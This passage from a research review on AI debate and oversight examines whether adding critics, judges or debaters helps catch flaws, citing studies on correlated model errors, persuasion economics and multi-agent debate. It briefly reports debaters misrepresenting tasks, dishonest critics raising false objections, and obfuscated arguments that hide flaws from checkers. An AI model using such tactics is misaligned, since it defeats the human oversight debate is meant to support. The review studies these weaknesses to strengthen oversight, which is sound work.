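Adding critics looks more promising, because only one of them has to find the flaw. If ten critics each have an independent 10% chance of finding it, at least one succeeds 65% of the time. Critics can also divide the work, so a thousand of them could each check one step of a 1,000-step argument, as long as somebody has written out every step.

Adding critics doesn't help if the same hard problem stops them all. Ten critics who cannot factor RSA-2048 are no more use than one. The limit can also be partial. Suppose half of all flaws are beyond every critic, and each critic has an independent 20% chance of finding any other flaw. Each critic then finds 10% of flaws on average. Ten critics together find 45%, compared with 65% if each had an independent 10% chance of finding any flaw, and no number of them would find more than half.

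*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) models people and AI systems passing statements to one another. When others had even a small chance of detecting each false claim, true statements came to dominate the network. An obfuscated argument is dangerous because the chance of detecting its flaw may be practically zero.

AI critics are also unlikely to err independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Better critics may therefore be more alike in what they miss.

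Two studies measured how much shared errors reduce the value of extra AI judges. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth two independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five had almost no benefit. If ten critics were likewise worth 3.5 independent ones, they would find the flaw in the earlier example about 31% of the time, not 65%. This estimate is rough because counting votes and finding a flaw are different tasks.

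*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) gives a more direct measurement. An AI auditor repeatedly read short programs that had passed their visible tests, looking for defects that only a hidden set of tests would reveal. One reading caught 10.7% of the defective programs. Eight readings caught 30.0%, but would have caught about 60% if they had been independent. Twenty readings by models from three families caught 48.2%.

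The extra readings also produced more false alarms. Eight readings flagged 16.0% of the correct programs, and the twenty readings flagged 36.0%. About a tenth of the programs that passed the visible tests were defective. Among 1,000 such programs, eight readings would therefore catch 30 of the 100 defective ones and wrongly flag 144 others. The twenty readings would catch 18 more defective programs and wrongly flag another 180. (Some of these flags may be justified, since a program can pass its hidden tests and still have a defect.)

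Many of the defects were missed because the written specification was incomplete. Three auditor models missed 57 defective programs altogether, and for 44 of these, two AI raters agreed that the specification did not determine what the hidden tests required. More readings of the same specification could not reliably reveal what it left out.

Giving the auditor a better instruction helped about as much as several more readings. Dong added a sentence telling the auditor to look for what the visible tests did not cover. On a smaller set of 56 defective programs, the number flagged in a single reading rose from 10 to 25. False alarms may have risen too, but the estimate was too imprecise to tell.

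Results from proof checking are similar. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran AI checkers up to eight times on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected an error. Even with eight runs, the checkers missed about 40% of the known errors. The checkers also reported several other problems per paper, some of which may have been real errors that the authors never mentioned.

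Barkallah and colleagues had more success by having an AI model rewrite each proof as short, self-contained blocks with explicit premises, then checking each block separately. On 16 AI-written proofs that mathematicians had refereed, one run of this method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for a plain reading. Further runs raised the 66% only to 71%, and repeating the plain reading hardly helped. The test had only 24 errors, so these percentages are rough, but rewriting the argument seems to have helped more than extra checkers did.

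False objections are a bigger problem in a debate than in these tests, because a dishonest critic makes them on purpose. Even honest critics will make many false objections if there are enough critics. If each of ten critics independently has a 5% chance of objecting to a sound argument, at least one will object about 40% of the time. The judge would then have to investigate many false objections or reject many sound arguments.

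One remedy is to check each objection before counting it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one component flags possible errors and a separate validator votes 16 times on each. The method can also screen alleged errors raised in a debate among several AI agents. It works only if the validator can tell a real error from a false one once it has been pointed out.

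A new critic may also be more useful than another opinion from an old one. In *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes an AI system for open mathematical problems, a critic that had seen earlier drafts of an incomplete solution accepted intermediate versions of it seven times, while a critic that hadn't seen the earlier drafts rejected all of those versions. The system's critics still made mistakes. They accepted a proof that human referees later rejected, and kept rejecting another that the referees considered right apart from minor revisions.

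### When competition brings out information

Economists have long argued that rival advocates bring out the truth. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied people who try to influence a decision by providing information that the decision maker can verify. As Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) explained in *Competition in Persuasion*, all the information comes out in this setting if, whatever the truth is, somebody wants it known. On a yes-or-no question, two debaters with opposite answers already meet this condition, so a third would add nothing.

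Milgrom and Roberts also found that competition is not generally enough if the decision maker is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although strongly opposed interests can make up for this. Their argument is about facts that someone knows and could disclose, so it does not cover a flaw that neither debater can find.

Gentzkow and Kamenica asked when competition makes senders reveal more than they would if they colluded. In one of their examples, competition makes senders reveal less. Two companies each sell a drug that works for 20% of patients. Half the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work for them. Each company can keep quiet or let every patient find out whether its drug will work for them.

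If both companies keep quiet, each sells to 25% of patients, because the cautious half buy nothing. If both reveal, each sells to 34%. But if only one reveals, it sells to 20% and its silent rival to 40%, because four fifths of the patients who always buy learn that the revealing company's drug won't work for them. Each company does better by keeping quiet whatever the other does, so both keep quiet and patients learn nothing.

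The result reverses if each company can also test its rival's drug. Each then wants to expose the other's failures, and in equilibrium all the information can be revealed. Debate resembles this version because each debater can attack the other's argument.

The general condition, called Blackwell-connectedness, is that whatever the other senders reveal, any one sender can add exactly enough to reach any more informative result that the whole group could have produced. If this holds, collusion never reveals more than competition does. If, in addition, all the senders can run the same tests, adding senders never makes the least informative equilibrium less informative.

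The requirement that senders have the same tests matters, because without it an extra sender can reduce the amount of information. Suppose each sender runs separate tests, and only the total number of tests counts. One sender most prefers a total of zero and another most prefers one, while both have exactly two as their second choice. With only these two senders, the total cannot settle at two or fewer, because one of them would always gain by changing it. If a third sender who does not care about the outcome runs two tests, neither of the others gains by adding more, so the total can stay at two.

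The theory gives a stronger result for debaters whose interests are strictly opposed. If both conditions hold, two such debaters are enough to reveal everything there is to reveal, so adding more cannot improve the outcome. But the model assumes that "no sender can drown out the information provided by others", for instance with a flood of useless messages. It also assumes that producing information takes no resources and that the receiver can process all of it without effort. These assumptions exclude arguments that take a lot of effort to read or have a flaw that is hard to find, so the theorem cannot show that more debaters would overcome obfuscation.

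The same difference helps explain why other economic models reach different results from Carlin's. In *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020), each sender reveals information about the quality of its own proposal to a receiver, who chooses one. As the number of senders grows, they reveal more and approach full disclosure. They all compete for the same receiver, and there is no separate group of confused receivers they could gain from instead.

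Some laboratory evidence supports the optimistic view. In an experiment also called *Competition in Persuasion*, Wu and Ye found that two competing senders revealed more in total than a single sender did. The experiment compared one sender with two, who spoke in turn and in public, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding a third or a tenth sender.

### Experiments that add AI agents

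No published experiment seems to have put three or more opposed AI debaters before a judge. The closest evidence comes from adding a second debater.

The second debater is more useful to a weak judge. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues on programming problems, using a stronger judge raised the judge's score by 0.11 to 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the judge heard only from the model that proposed the solution. When a critic also took part, the score hardly changed. The stronger judge could apparently find for itself much of what the critic had pointed out to the weaker one.

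An extra turn can have a similar effect to an extra debater. Kenton and colleagues trained Alice with a weakened judge but let her reply to the critic, and her answers became almost as accurate as when they trained her with the normal judge and no reply.

Adding a second debater can also make AI models much worse at detecting mistakes. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of AI models whether answers written by GPT-4 contained mistakes. In the competitive version, the two models defended opposite verdicts before a judge, which was the same model as the first debater. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. GPT-4o mini scored 81 alone but 62 as the judge of a debate between itself and Llama 3.1 70B. For four of the six pairings, competitive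 debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone.

The judges missed many more mistakes after hearing a debate. Debaters misrepresented what the task required and made overconfident claims, and longer debates gave worse results. When Chen, Niu and colleagues instead told the same two models to supply missing evidence and concede correct points, the score was 84, slightly higher than either model scored alone.

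They explained the failure with a model of cheap talk, in which messages cost nothing and nobody has to tell the truth. Such a debate can settle into an equilibrium where the messages carry no information, so competition alone doesn't guarantee improvement. In Milgrom and Roberts's setting, by contrast, the decision maker can verify what people disclose. The uninformative equilibrium is a worst case, though, and they accept that other experiments have found competitive debate informative. The judge here was also as capable as one of the debaters and could already spot most mistakes alone, so a debate could harm its judgment far more than improve it.

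Nearly all studies with larger numbers of agents concern deliberation, in which several agents exchange reasoning to reach a better answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) distinguishes this from debate before a judge. Agents in a deliberation usually have no assigned falsehood to defend and nothing to gain from confusing anyone, so these experiments test whether a group can pool what it knows.

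Adding agents to a deliberation usually helps a little. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), going from two agents to six raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6% on maths problems and from 66.6% to 70.2% on maths problems with images. *L-MAD* (2026) found a modest gain in legal reasoning from using five agents instead of two. Longer discussions did not help in either study, and they lowered accuracy on the legal tasks.

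Other results conflict. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) cites one study in which accuracy dropped significantly between five and ten agents, and others in which it kept improving up to seven or eight. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025), results had still not stabilized with 80 agents, and agents placed later in the order had more influence on the outcome.

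Much of the benefit may come from counting answers, and little from the discussion. *Debate or Vote* (2025) shows that a majority vote among enough independent agents is almost certain to be right if each is even slightly more likely to choose the correct answer than any other. For example, if 101 independent agents each have a 55% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is right about 84% of the time. In the paper's model of discussion, the agents' average accuracy is not expected to change from one round to the next.

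Discussion can even make a majority vote less reliable, because it makes the agents less independent. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that agents were less likely to correct a mistake when most of the group shared it. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), discussion among three agents improved little on a majority vote over their first answers and made them more likely to be wrong together. Agreement among three agents is therefore weaker evidence for their answer if they reached it after discussion than if they reached it separately.
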